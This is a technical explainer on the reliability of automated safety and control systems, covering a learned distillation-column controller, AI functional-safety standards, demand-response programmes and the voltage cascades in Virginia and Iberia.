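Automatic diagnostics look for faults between tests. For instance, a transmitter can compare its reading with a second one and raise an alarm if they drift apart. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks find. If a channel has 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours and diagnostics find 60% of them, the undetected rate is the 10⁻⁶ used above. Raising coverage to 90% would reduce the probability of failure to 1.1 × 10⁻³, provided that the plant repairs detected faults within hours or shuts down until it can.

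Multiple channels also need a voting rule, and plant engineers face the same trade-off as grid engineers between missed and false trips. The table uses the failure rate, yearly test and 5% common-cause share from above, plus an assumed false-trip rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each channel and an assumed repair time of at most eight hours.

| Voting rule | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between false trips |
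|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 11 years |
| Either of two | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 years |
| Both of two | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | about 230 years |
| Any two of three | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 230 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is common in large plants because it nearly matches the best result in both columns. Plants often use it only for the sensors because a third large valve is expensive.

A false trip can halt production for days, but more importantly, it can be dangerous. Shutting down and restarting a plant takes it through unusual temperatures and levels, and staff do more of the work by hand. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened during a start-up. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to bypass the function that causes them, leaving it unable to respond to a real fault.

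### A learned controller on two valves

Everything above concerns fixed logic in the safety layer. The best-documented case of learned control in a process plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the controller.

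A distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant separates substances with close boiling points. Operators had to hold its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam, and rain or snow could upset the balance. Most of the plant already ran on conventional automation. PID control adjusts a valve based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, while advanced process control uses a model of the process to choose targets for PID loops. Neither had handled this task well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report of an ENEOS manager's talk that Yokogawa sponsored.

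Yokogawa trained a controller in a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Engineers then checked the controller against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. For six months the controller only recommended valve positions, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it moved the valves itself.

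The ENEOS manager said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits bounded the model's output, and the alarms, interlocks (fixed logic that blocks unsafe actions) and emergency shutdown stayed unchanged. Operators could switch the model off and return to the ordinary control system.

The controller ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it needed monitoring but basically no human intervention, and that the product met its specifications. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

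ENEOS formally adopted the controller after about another year of operation, through temperature changes of around 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to all of the plant's steam use, and may not apply to all of the column's. Plant staff said a person cannot work both valves at once, so some of the saving may come from coordinating them, which a better conventional controller might also have done.

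The supplier's accounts also differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but if they are the same one, the evidence for robustness is weaker than the announcement implies.

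By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems traceable to the model, according to Control Global. This is good evidence that learned control can do this job day after day, but much weaker evidence of safety, because the published accounts don't report how often the rule-based limits or interlocks intervened.

Aramco and Yokogawa have since commissioned several coordinated learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The controllers run the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions, but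 a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Yokogawa brought the technology into CENTUM, its main plant control system, on 19 November 2026, when it began selling a version with AI functions as standard, according to *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Not every plant that buys it will have six months of operator review or a team as keen as the one at Yokkaichi.

The choice of controller affects safety even if the shutdown system stays the same, because the expected number of accidents depends on both how often the plant needs the shutdown and how often the shutdown fails. If a learned controller pushed the column towards its pressure limit once a year instead of once every ten years, ruptures would become ten times as frequent with the same safety system. Four trouble-free years at one column are too few to show that a controller will push it towards that limit only once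 every ten years.

### Why learned software has no failure rate

The formula for failure on demand does not suit a learned function, because the formula describes parts that wear out or break at random. If 1,000 valves each serve for 1,000 hours at a rate of 10⁻⁶ faults per hour, about one will develop a hidden fault, and nobody can predict which.

A trained network with fixed weights does not wear out or have a failure rate, although the hardware it runs on does. Given the same measurements, the network produces the same output, right or wrong, on its first day and in its tenth year. Its errors are systematic failures, which have a definite cause and disappear only when somebody changes the design, the procedures or the documentation.

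The rest of the reliability arithmetic also fails for a neural network. Repeating a proof test on an unchanged network gives the same result, so testing more often gains nothing. Two copies of the network make the same mistakes at the same time, so their common-cause share is 100% and the two-channel formula gives the single-channel result. Two networks with different training might do better, but both may fail in a kind of emergency that neither training set included, and nobody has field data on how often this happens.

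Engineers could instead measure the share of test emergencies that a network handles wrongly, but the result is only as good as the match between the test cases and future emergencies, which is hard to establish when emergencies are rare. For example, a network that handles 999 out of 1,000 simulated pressure rises correctly has a measured failure probability of 10⁻³, which looks like SIL 2. If the one it missed was the only very fast rise in the test set, and a third of real emergencies are very fast, the network might miss as many as a third of real emergencies.

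Ordinary software has systematic failures, much like the wrong relay settings on the grid. IEC 61508 addresses them by requiring particular methods of specification, coding, review and testing rather than assigning the code a failure rate. Those methods work because an engineer can start from a requirement, such as closing the valve at 10 bar, and find the lines of code that meet it. A neural network has no such lines because thousands of numbers jointly produce its output.

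### What the standards bodies propose

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international document on AI in functional safety. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

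The report proposes sorting each use of AI by two criteria, one of which is how close the AI comes to the safety function. The plant examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to shut off the steam |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make such decisions | Diagnostics that flag a sticking valve |
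| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the plant needs the shutdown |
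| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A forecast of next month's sales |

The Yokkaichi controller would fit level C, because the report's example of that level is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

The other classification is based on how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I. They only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to fill the gap. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. One product can span several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

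The level and class together determine which rule applies. At levels A to C, a Class II technology must meet additional requirements suited to its use, while no known method reduces the risk of a Class III technology enough. At level D, the existing approach to risk reduction applies to every class. The report also restricts levels A to C to models that finish learning before entering service, because a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

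The general scheme is useful for sorting cases, but the hard decision is between Class II and Class III. A vendor who can list some extra tests will argue for Class II, and the scheme gives no way to decide whether those tests are good enough for a particular column.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because a gap in existing standards makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the first part is meant to supplement existing functional safety standards, not replace them. The vote on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems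 — Part 3*. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a plant could not yet rely on it as a settled basis for approval.

TR 5469 takes most of its safety definitions from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. IEC committees have been working on a third edition for several years. Anyone reading a safety device's certificate should check which edition of the standard it refers to.

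### Should machine learning perform safety functions?

There is a strong case against using a neural network for the steam valve on the column. The function has to compare one pressure with one limit, and engineers can fully check the few lines of fixed logic needed to do that. A neural network would introduce errors that are harder to find, with no obvious benefit.

Learning is also weakest in emergencies, when a safety function matters most, because training data come mostly from ordinary days. TR 5469 warns that a model can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. If the same simulator trained both the controller and the safety function, a flaw in it could affect both at once, as a fault in a shared sensor could. The Yokkaichi plant saved energy without taking any of these risks.

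The case for allowing machine learning is that it might detect hazards that no simple measurement captures. A camera system might recognise a worker inside a robot's reach, or a vapour cloud drifting from a flange where nobody installed a gas detector. The alternative there is often a person watching a screen, or no monitoring at all. BSI's notice cites autonomous vehicles and mobile robots as areas where machine learning has begun to be used in safety-critical systems. A total ban would also rule out machine-learning diagnostics that might find a sticking valve months before the next proof test.

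Both arguments can be right because they concern different functions. Where a pressure, level or temperature reading identifies the danger, plants should keep using fixed logic. Where no such reading does, a learned detector may be worth having if its model is frozen, engineers have defined its permitted operating conditions, and the plant claims no more risk reduction than the evidence supports. Runtime monitors can also check the detector.

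The easiest arrangement to defend lets the learned detector trip the plant but not prevent a trip. Fixed logic still closes the valve at 10 bar whatever the detector does, so the plant is no worse protected than before if the detector misses an emergency. The drawback is more false trips. If the detector stops production twice a year without cause, managers will want to switch it off or have it screen out trips that look false. Screening would let it override the fixed logic, and one wrong output could then keep steam flowing when the fixed logic would have shut it off.

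## How do automated demand systems in cities work, and how do they fail?

Software now remotely adjusts some of the equipment that creates a city's demand for electricity, heat and water. This equipment belongs to thousands of people and organisations, whereas a chemical plant has one owner, one control room and a shutdown valve that its engineers can test. Most thermostat programmes send out simple schedules, some buildings use optimisation, and a few cooling plants use learned controllers.

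### Homes that act as a power plant

A virtual power plant is a pool of home batteries, thermostats, car chargers or other small devices that one company, the aggregator, operates together. When the grid is short of power, the aggregator discharges the batteries, delays car charging and raises thermostat settings by a few degrees. Utilities call such changes in consumption "demand response".

On 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California discharged together from 7 to 9 pm, supplying a steady average of 539 megawatts, about 1.9% of the grid's net peak demand, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test*. This is good evidence that a large fleet can sustain its output for two hours, but it was a practice run for heatwaves later that summer, according to pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested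 as one distributed power plant* (2025). The two biggest aggregators in the test, Tesla and Sunrun, also commissioned the analysis, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’*. Australia has since dispatched a smaller fleet during an actual heatwave, as Parkinson (2026) described in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*.

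Thermostats are harder to rely on than batteries, because people get hot and turn the cooling back on, whereas discharging a battery inconveniences nobody. Huston, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*, used a randomised trial to measure the effect of Ontario's thermostat programme in 2024. They compared electricity meter readings from homes whose thermostats the programme adjusted with readings from homes it left alone. The right-hand column scales their results up to the programme's average of about 139,000 participants.

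| Period | Change per thermostat | Change across the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hour before the event (pre-cooling) | +0.546 kW | about +76 MW |
| Three-hour event | −0.590 kW | −82 MW |
| First hour after the event | +0.173 kW | about +24 MW |

On average, the measured reduction was only 60% of what the company that ran the events had reported. The company estimated savings from how long each air conditioner ran and assumed that every unit drew 3.5 kilowatts, so it missed the electricity used by fans that people switched on to stay cool. The trial may understate the reduction, because its households normally ran their air conditioning about 16% less than other participants. Even so, a grid operator that relied on the company's figures could be well short of power on a hot afternoon. The *2025 Year in Review* from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, gives an average reduction of 210.8 megawatts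 with about 280,000 thermostats registered, but that figure is preliminary and has not yet been evaluated.

### Planning ahead with a model

Model predictive control is the most developed form of anticipatory control in buildings. The controller forecasts the weather, prices and demand, then uses a model of the building to find the cheapest series of actions that keeps the temperature within limits. It carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements, updates the forecast and plans again. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues) compares the method to a satnav that keeps recalculating the route.

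For cooling, a simple version of the problem is:

minimise the sum of pₖ × uₖ over the next N hours

subject to

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + hₖ − c × uₖ

T_min ≤ Tₖ ≤ T_max

0 ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max

Here pₖ is the price of electricity in hour k, uₖ the electricity the air conditioner uses, and Tₖ the indoor temperature at the start of the hour. The building would warm by hₖ degrees in that hour with the cooling off, and each kilowatt-hour cools it by c degrees.

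For example, a small office at 24°C warms by 1°C an hour without cooling. Each kilowatt-hour the air conditioner uses cools the office by 0.2°C, so it needs 5 kilowatt-hours every hour to hold 24°C and can use up to 20. The temperature may range from 21 to 26°C but must be back at 24°C by 9 pm, and electricity costs four times as much from 5 to 8 pm.

| Hour | Price per kWh | Use when holding 24°C | Use under the plan | Temperature at end of hour under the plan |
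|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 pm | $0.10 | 5 kWh | 10 kWh | 23°C |
| 5–6 pm | $0.40 | 5 kWh | 0 | 24°C |
| 6–7 pm | $0.40 | 5 kWh | 0 | 25°C |
| 7–8 pm | $0.40 | 5 kWh | 0 | 26°C |
| 8–9 pm | $0.10 | 5 kWh | 15 kWh | 24°C |
| Total | | $7.00 | $2.50 | |

The plan uses the same 25 kilowatt-hours and saves money only by moving them to cheaper hours. In this simple model, deeper pre-cooling would cost the same. A real building absorbs more heat when it is colder, so the cheapest plan cools it no more than necessary and lets it reach the upper temperature limit exactly as the peak ends.

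Real savings are usually smaller than 64%. Pritoni and colleagues report cost reductions of 10 to 70% on the controlled equipment in four Californian field tests, but the prices were invented for the experiment. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of heating and cooling and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

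A common mistake is to control a few rooms and ignore the heat flowing in from adjacent rooms. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a heated building in which the controlled quarter appeared to save $1.83 over five days. Heating the other three-quarters cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62.

Reinforcement learning can do the same job with less setup, though not necessarily better. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tried each method for a month in one occupied house in Indiana. Predictive control cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% and reinforcement learning by 20.9%, but the uncertainty on both figures is far wider than the gap between them. Reinforcement learning kept the house cooler,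 and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The researchers estimated that a new installation would take about six days with reinforcement learning and nine with predictive control.

### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the evening turns out hotter than forecast, and the office warms by 1.5°C an hour from 5 pm. It reaches 26°C at 7 pm, an hour early. The controller then has to run the air conditioner through the last expensive hour, using 7.5 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3.00. With a correct forecast, it would have done the same cooling before 5 pm for $0.75.

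The people in the office notice nothing, but the grid operator might, because the office is drawing 7.5 kilowatts, the same as one with no predictive controller, and the demand reduction has disappeared. If 1,000 offices rely on the same weather forecast, the grid loses 7.5 megawatts of expected reduction at once on an unusually hot evening, when it is most likely to need that reduction.

Something similar happens with ordinary thermostat programmes. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested thermostats in 63 Californian homes from 2023 to 2025 (*Beyond Automation*). The reduction in demand grew with the outdoor temperature up to about 43°C (110°F) and then shrank, probably because air conditioners had to restart sooner to hold even the higher target temperature. The sample was small, but the finding matters because grid emergencies tend to happen in extreme heat. The Ontario trial cannot confirm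 or rule out this effect, because the average temperature during its hottest event was 31.6°C.

The model of the building can also go out of date. In a Californian office that Pritoni and colleagues describe, two of four rooftop cooling units lost their compressors, and the controller partly compensated by ventilating at night. But when staff closed the outside air dampers during a wildfire, researchers had to write a special "smoke mode". The paper's summary of results lists both as automatic responses, although the second required the researchers' intervention. A building without a research team might have kept a controller whose plans depended on outside air it could no longer draw in.

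### The rebound peak

Air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, so a large group draws far less than its maximum. A demand-response event raises all their target temperatures at once, which makes them switch together. Suppose 10,000 homes have air conditioners that each draw 3 kilowatts and run 40% of the time on a hot evening. Together they use 12 megawatts. When an event begins, nearly all the units switch off at first. When it ends, every house is too warm, so every unit starts at once and demand jumps to 30 megawatts. That is 18 megawatts above normal, more than the 12 megawatts the event saved.

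Releasing the homes in four groups, half an hour apart, would greatly reduce the peak. If each house needs half an hour to cool down, one group draws 7.5 megawatts at full power while the other three together draw at most 9, so the peak is about 16.5 megawatts. But the last group stays warm for an extra hour and a half.

Bringing devices back gradually after a demand reduction can limit the rebound in electricity use. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) describes a field test in which releasing a group of heat pumps simultaneously produced a rebound of 64.8 kilowatts, while staggering the release kept it below 32.6 kilowatts. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) describes a simulation in which the rebound was about as large as the original reduction and lasted about an hour. Gradually restoring the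 target temperatures eliminated the rebound.

Ontario's measured rebound was less than a third of the reduction, much smaller than in the worked example. Pre-cooling had already provided some of the cooling, and between 14 and 33% of participants had overridden the event and started cooling again early. An hourly average would also hide a ten-minute spike. Demand rose more before the event, when pre-cooling increased it by almost as much as the event later cut it. If the grid had become short of power an hour earlier than forecast, the programme would have made the shortage worse.

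Staggering can also keep the reduction in demand steadier. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) describes a Sacramento programme with 28,306 directly controlled participants in 2025. A normal event achieves most of its savings in the first hour, and the savings then shrink as houses warm up and people override the change. The utility began activating homes in waves, so that new homes replaced those whose savings were shrinking, and it got closer to a constant reduction each year.

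Car chargers can synchronise without any aggregator. If a cheap tariff starts at midnight and 10,000 cars begin charging at 7 kilowatts each, demand rises by 70 megawatts almost instantly. Britain requires new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, which slows the same increase to about 7 megawatts a minute. The rule is cheap to implement and needs no communication between chargers.

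### Lost connections and shared clouds

A command to a thermostat often passes through several companies' systems. In the Californian trial, the aggregator sent schedules to the manufacturer's cloud service, which translated them and sent them to each home. Some thermostats never responded, generally because they had lost their Wi-Fi connection. A thermostat that goes offline during an event can still return to normal if the original command included an end time, but if it has to wait for a second message, the house may stay hot until somebody notices.

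Predictive controllers for whole buildings also need a steady supply of measurements and forecasts. Pritoni and colleagues found that a server restart or a discontinued software interface could leave the optimiser without data, and that such interruptions kept happening. Their field tests needed constant human monitoring, which they call "PhD-in-the-loop".

A fault in one manufacturer's cloud could affect a whole fleet. In the California battery test, Tesla units supplied 459 megawatts and units from other manufacturers supplied 81, according to ESS News' *California home batteries replacing gas plants, saving hundreds of millions of dollars*. A bad software update from Tesla could therefore have removed about 85% of the output. Chemical plants are also exposed to this kind of common-cause failure.

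### Homes that no operator sees

Most people seem to tolerate thermostat events. In the Ontario survey, 53% of respondents with one brand of thermostat and 69% with another reported little or no effect on comfort. But comfort surveys are poor evidence about rare harm. A few extra degrees may be dangerous for somebody who is old or ill, particularly if their air conditioner was already cooling poorly. The Ontario evaluation was designed to measure electricity, costs, jobs and participants' experience, not health. Electricity data alone could be misleading, because when an air conditioner breaks down during an event, the drop in its electricity use looks like a successful response.

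The main safeguard is that residents can override the change, but this works only if they notice the heat and know what to do. Bourg and colleagues' partners interviewed people about one thermostat brand, and none of them had seen the notifications. The other brand let aggregators block overrides, though the trial did not use this option. A fixed maximum indoor temperature, stored in the thermostat, would be a sensible addition because it would end the event without waiting for a person to act. It would not help if the air conditioner were broken.

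Better forecasting does not necessarily make events easier for residents to tolerate. Bourg and colleagues saw slightly more overrides on days with pre-cooling, and residents said they felt the later warmth more, although utilities often claim that pre-cooling improves comfort. In another test, the aggregator changed the target every hour to follow prices more closely. Residents received up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed all of its commands on any test day.

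### Learned control of data-centre cooling

From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres, who found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By 2018, a new version controlled the cooling automatically, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions and picks the most efficient remaining action that satisfies the safety limits.

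The cloud system then checks the chosen action against limits that operators have set, and the data centre's local controls check it again. If the learned controller breaks a limit, the plant switches smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. The engineers restricted the controller to a narrow range of conditions and accepted smaller savings.

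Google reported that cooling efficiency improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. These figures measure the energy used per unit of cooling, not the energy used by the whole data centre. As with the Yokkaichi column, the published account doesn't include how often the safety limits intervened. Google and DeepMind later tested a related controller with the equipment maker Trane at two other sites, where it saved 9% and 13% of energy, according to results published in 2022.

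Other large cooling plants use predictive control with a physical model. On a Californian campus, Pritoni and colleagues' controller used a two-million-gallon tank of chilled water to move about 80% of the cooling load out of the hours when electricity was expensive. Passing clouds could cut the campus's solar output by two megawatts in under 15 minutes, so the controller had to update its plan quickly to reduce the risk of a new peak in demand from the grid.

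### Heat, water and traffic

A district heating company can use the same method to warm buildings before the morning peak, storing heat in the buildings and pipes. If every building instead leaves its night-time setting at 6 am, the network has a rebound peak in heat demand. A water utility can use the method to fill its raised tanks when electricity is cheap, with water level replacing indoor temperature in the equations. If it lets a tank run low based on the forecast, a burst main or a large fire can empty the tank, so utilities commonly keep a reserve and use simple level switches to start the pumps.

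Adaptive traffic signals count vehicles with detectors in or above the road and lengthen the green light where queues are building. A detector stuck on "occupied" can keep triggering green lights for an empty street all day. This wastes time but seldom causes a crash, because a separate fixed-logic monitor checks the lamps and switches the junction to a safe state, such as flashing red, if two conflicting directions get a green light. A power cut can shut the signals off completely, and driverless cars may then stop to wait for human confirmation.

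### Who checks what

Traffic signals come closest to the chemical plant practice of keeping an independent safety layer. The adaptive software can be as complicated as the city likes because it cannot override the monitor. A European standard, EN 12675, sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers. One of the Californian homes had a similar arrangement for its electrical panel: a predictive controller planned a day ahead, while simple rules reduced the load within a fraction of a second if the panel neared its limit. Thermostat programmes seldom have an independent layer for indoor heat.

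| What needs checking | Who usually checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical safety of a battery or charger | Test laboratories, before sale | The effect of thousands acting together |
| Size of a demand reduction | The aggregator, and in some programmes an independent evaluator | Brief spikes; harm to residents |
| Temperature in a home | The resident | Danger to somebody who is asleep, ill or unaware |
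| Limits on data-centre cooling | The operator's own engineers | Mistakes that an outsider might find |
| Conflicting green lights | An independent monitor at the junction | Delays from badly timed signals |

Checks on past performance can also become outdated. *The Uniform Methods Project*, a US protocol for evaluating smart thermostats, points out that manufacturers can update a thermostat's software over the internet and change how much energy it saves. Good results from one summer may therefore not apply to the software now in use. Engineers at a chemical plant would normally review a change to the shutdown logic before using it.

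Responsibility is also divided. A utility may call the event, an aggregator choose the homes and a manufacturer decide how much to change each thermostat's setting. Some manufacturers, including ecobee, also adjust customers' thermostats under their own programmes. Pritoni and colleagues describe accountability for failures in the automated control of commercial buildings as "poorly defined". North American grid companies must investigate their breaker trips, but demand-response programmes generally do not require anyone to find out why a particular house overheated.

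## How can local automatic protection endanger the whole grid?

Data centres in northern Virginia have dropped off the grid together without any command, unlike thermostats in a demand-response programme, which switch together because one company sends them the same command. Each data centre has equipment that moves its computers to backup power when the grid's voltage is abnormal. Three times since July 2024, so many sites did this at once that the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand or more. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, power plants disconnected themselves in quick succession until the mainland of both countries lost power. All of this equipment runs on fixed logic, and most of it did what its owners had set it to do.

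### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to earth, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared it in 42 milliseconds, but the utility had set the line to reclose three times at each end, and every attempt fed the fault again. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* lists six voltage dips in 82 seconds, which cut the voltage in the surrounding area to between 25 and 40% of normal.

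Servers can crash if they lose power even this briefly, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the servers and the grid. A battery UPS takes over almost instantly and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. A diesel rotary UPS uses a flywheel to carry the load while an engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

Some owners add logic that counts voltage dips. When the count reaches a set limit, typically three within one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it. This makes sense for a single building, because its batteries hold enough energy to bridge a short gap or start the generators, and a supply that dips three times in a minute may be about to fail completely.

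The table applies the typical setting to the sequence on the faulted line.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Dips in the past minute | Response of a site with the typical counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails | 1 | Battery for a moment, then back to the grid |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 2 | Battery for a moment, then back to the grid |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end recloses again | 3 | Moves to backup and stays there |
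| 4 | 21.3 | The other end recloses again | 4 | Already off the grid |
| 5 | 76.2 | The first end makes its last attempt | 2 | Already off the grid |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt | 2 | Already off the grid |

Data centres' own equipment disconnected all of the load that was lost, about 1,500 megawatts. About 1,260 megawatts of it disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

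Changing one setting on either side would have prevented most of the loss. There were never more than four dips in a minute, so a counter set to five would not have tripped. A three-dip counter would not have tripped either if the line had waited slightly over a minute before its second round of attempts, although the line would then stay out longer after faults that clear slowly. Protection engineers routinely compare the timing of neighbouring relays in this way. Here the two settings belonged to different companies, and the grid's operators did not expect the loss.

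The grid coped easily. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

### One fault, two waves

A similar event removed about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure caused a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Relays correctly disconnected the line, and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid, according to PJM.

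Voltage drops along a heavily loaded line, so grid companies keep capacitors switched on to compensate. When the load suddenly disappears, so does the drop, but the capacitors are still pushing the voltage up. In July, a group of data centres disconnected in response to a fault, and their disconnection raised the voltage far enough that a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, disconnected as well.

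PJM and Dominion, the local utility, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, and demand across PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. However, the two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts. Some battery-backed sites may have returned before the second wave left, but PJM's account doesn't explain the difference. A later notice, PJM (2026), gives a total of nearly 3,900 megawatts.

The counting scheme probably does not explain the first wave, because PJM describes a single fault, not a series. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". Removing every dip counter in Virginia would therefore help if the 2024 event happened again, but it might not help with a repeat of the 2026 one.

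A simple model shows how much a second wave matters. Suppose each megawatt that leaves drives off another r megawatts, each of those drives off r more, and so on. The total loss is then

first wave × (1 + r + r² + …) = first wave ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

For July 2026, r is about 0.37 (1,099 ÷ 2,970), which would limit the total loss to 1.6 times the first wave even if nobody intervened. At an r of 0.9, the total would be ten times the first wave. At 1 or above, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect or something else changes. In practice r is not constant, and it jumps when the voltage reaches a level at which many devices are set to trip.

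### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

High voltage also drove the blackout in Spain and Portugal, but there it disconnected generation instead of demand. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies. The sequence described here comes mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

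Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing any work. Engineers call this reactive power. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so grid companies absorb the excess with shunt reactors, which are large coils they can switch on and off.

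Several things had already made high voltage more likely by 12:30 that day:

- Power had been oscillating across the European grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure, which also reduced the flow on some lines and so raised their voltage, though not beyond the permitted range.
- Voltage had been low during the oscillations, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. The rest needed manual switching.
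- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbs 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power, while producing 100 megawatts will absorb only 10 when it produces 50, even if the grid's voltage is rising.
- Some conventional power stations were absorbing less than operators expected of them.

Spain's margin for error was also small, at most 5 kilovolts. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts.

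| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A generator's transformer trips in Granada, and 355 megawatts of wind and solar go with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar trip in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of solar and wind trip across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and the peninsula's generators lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France have all opened |

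The Granada plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. The higher voltage tripped more plants that had also been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose again. Each of the three groups that tripped was larger than the one before, whereas successive losses in Virginia shrank. Smaller plants were also tripping, so r can't be measured accurately from these groups.

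The loss of generation also made the frequency fall, and automatic load shedding disconnected pumps and then ordinary customers. This is the correct response to a shortage of power, but it raises the voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. High voltage continued to disconnect generators while the relays responded to the low frequency. The panel concluded that load shedding could not stop this blackout because the blackout was an overvoltage collapse.

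The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

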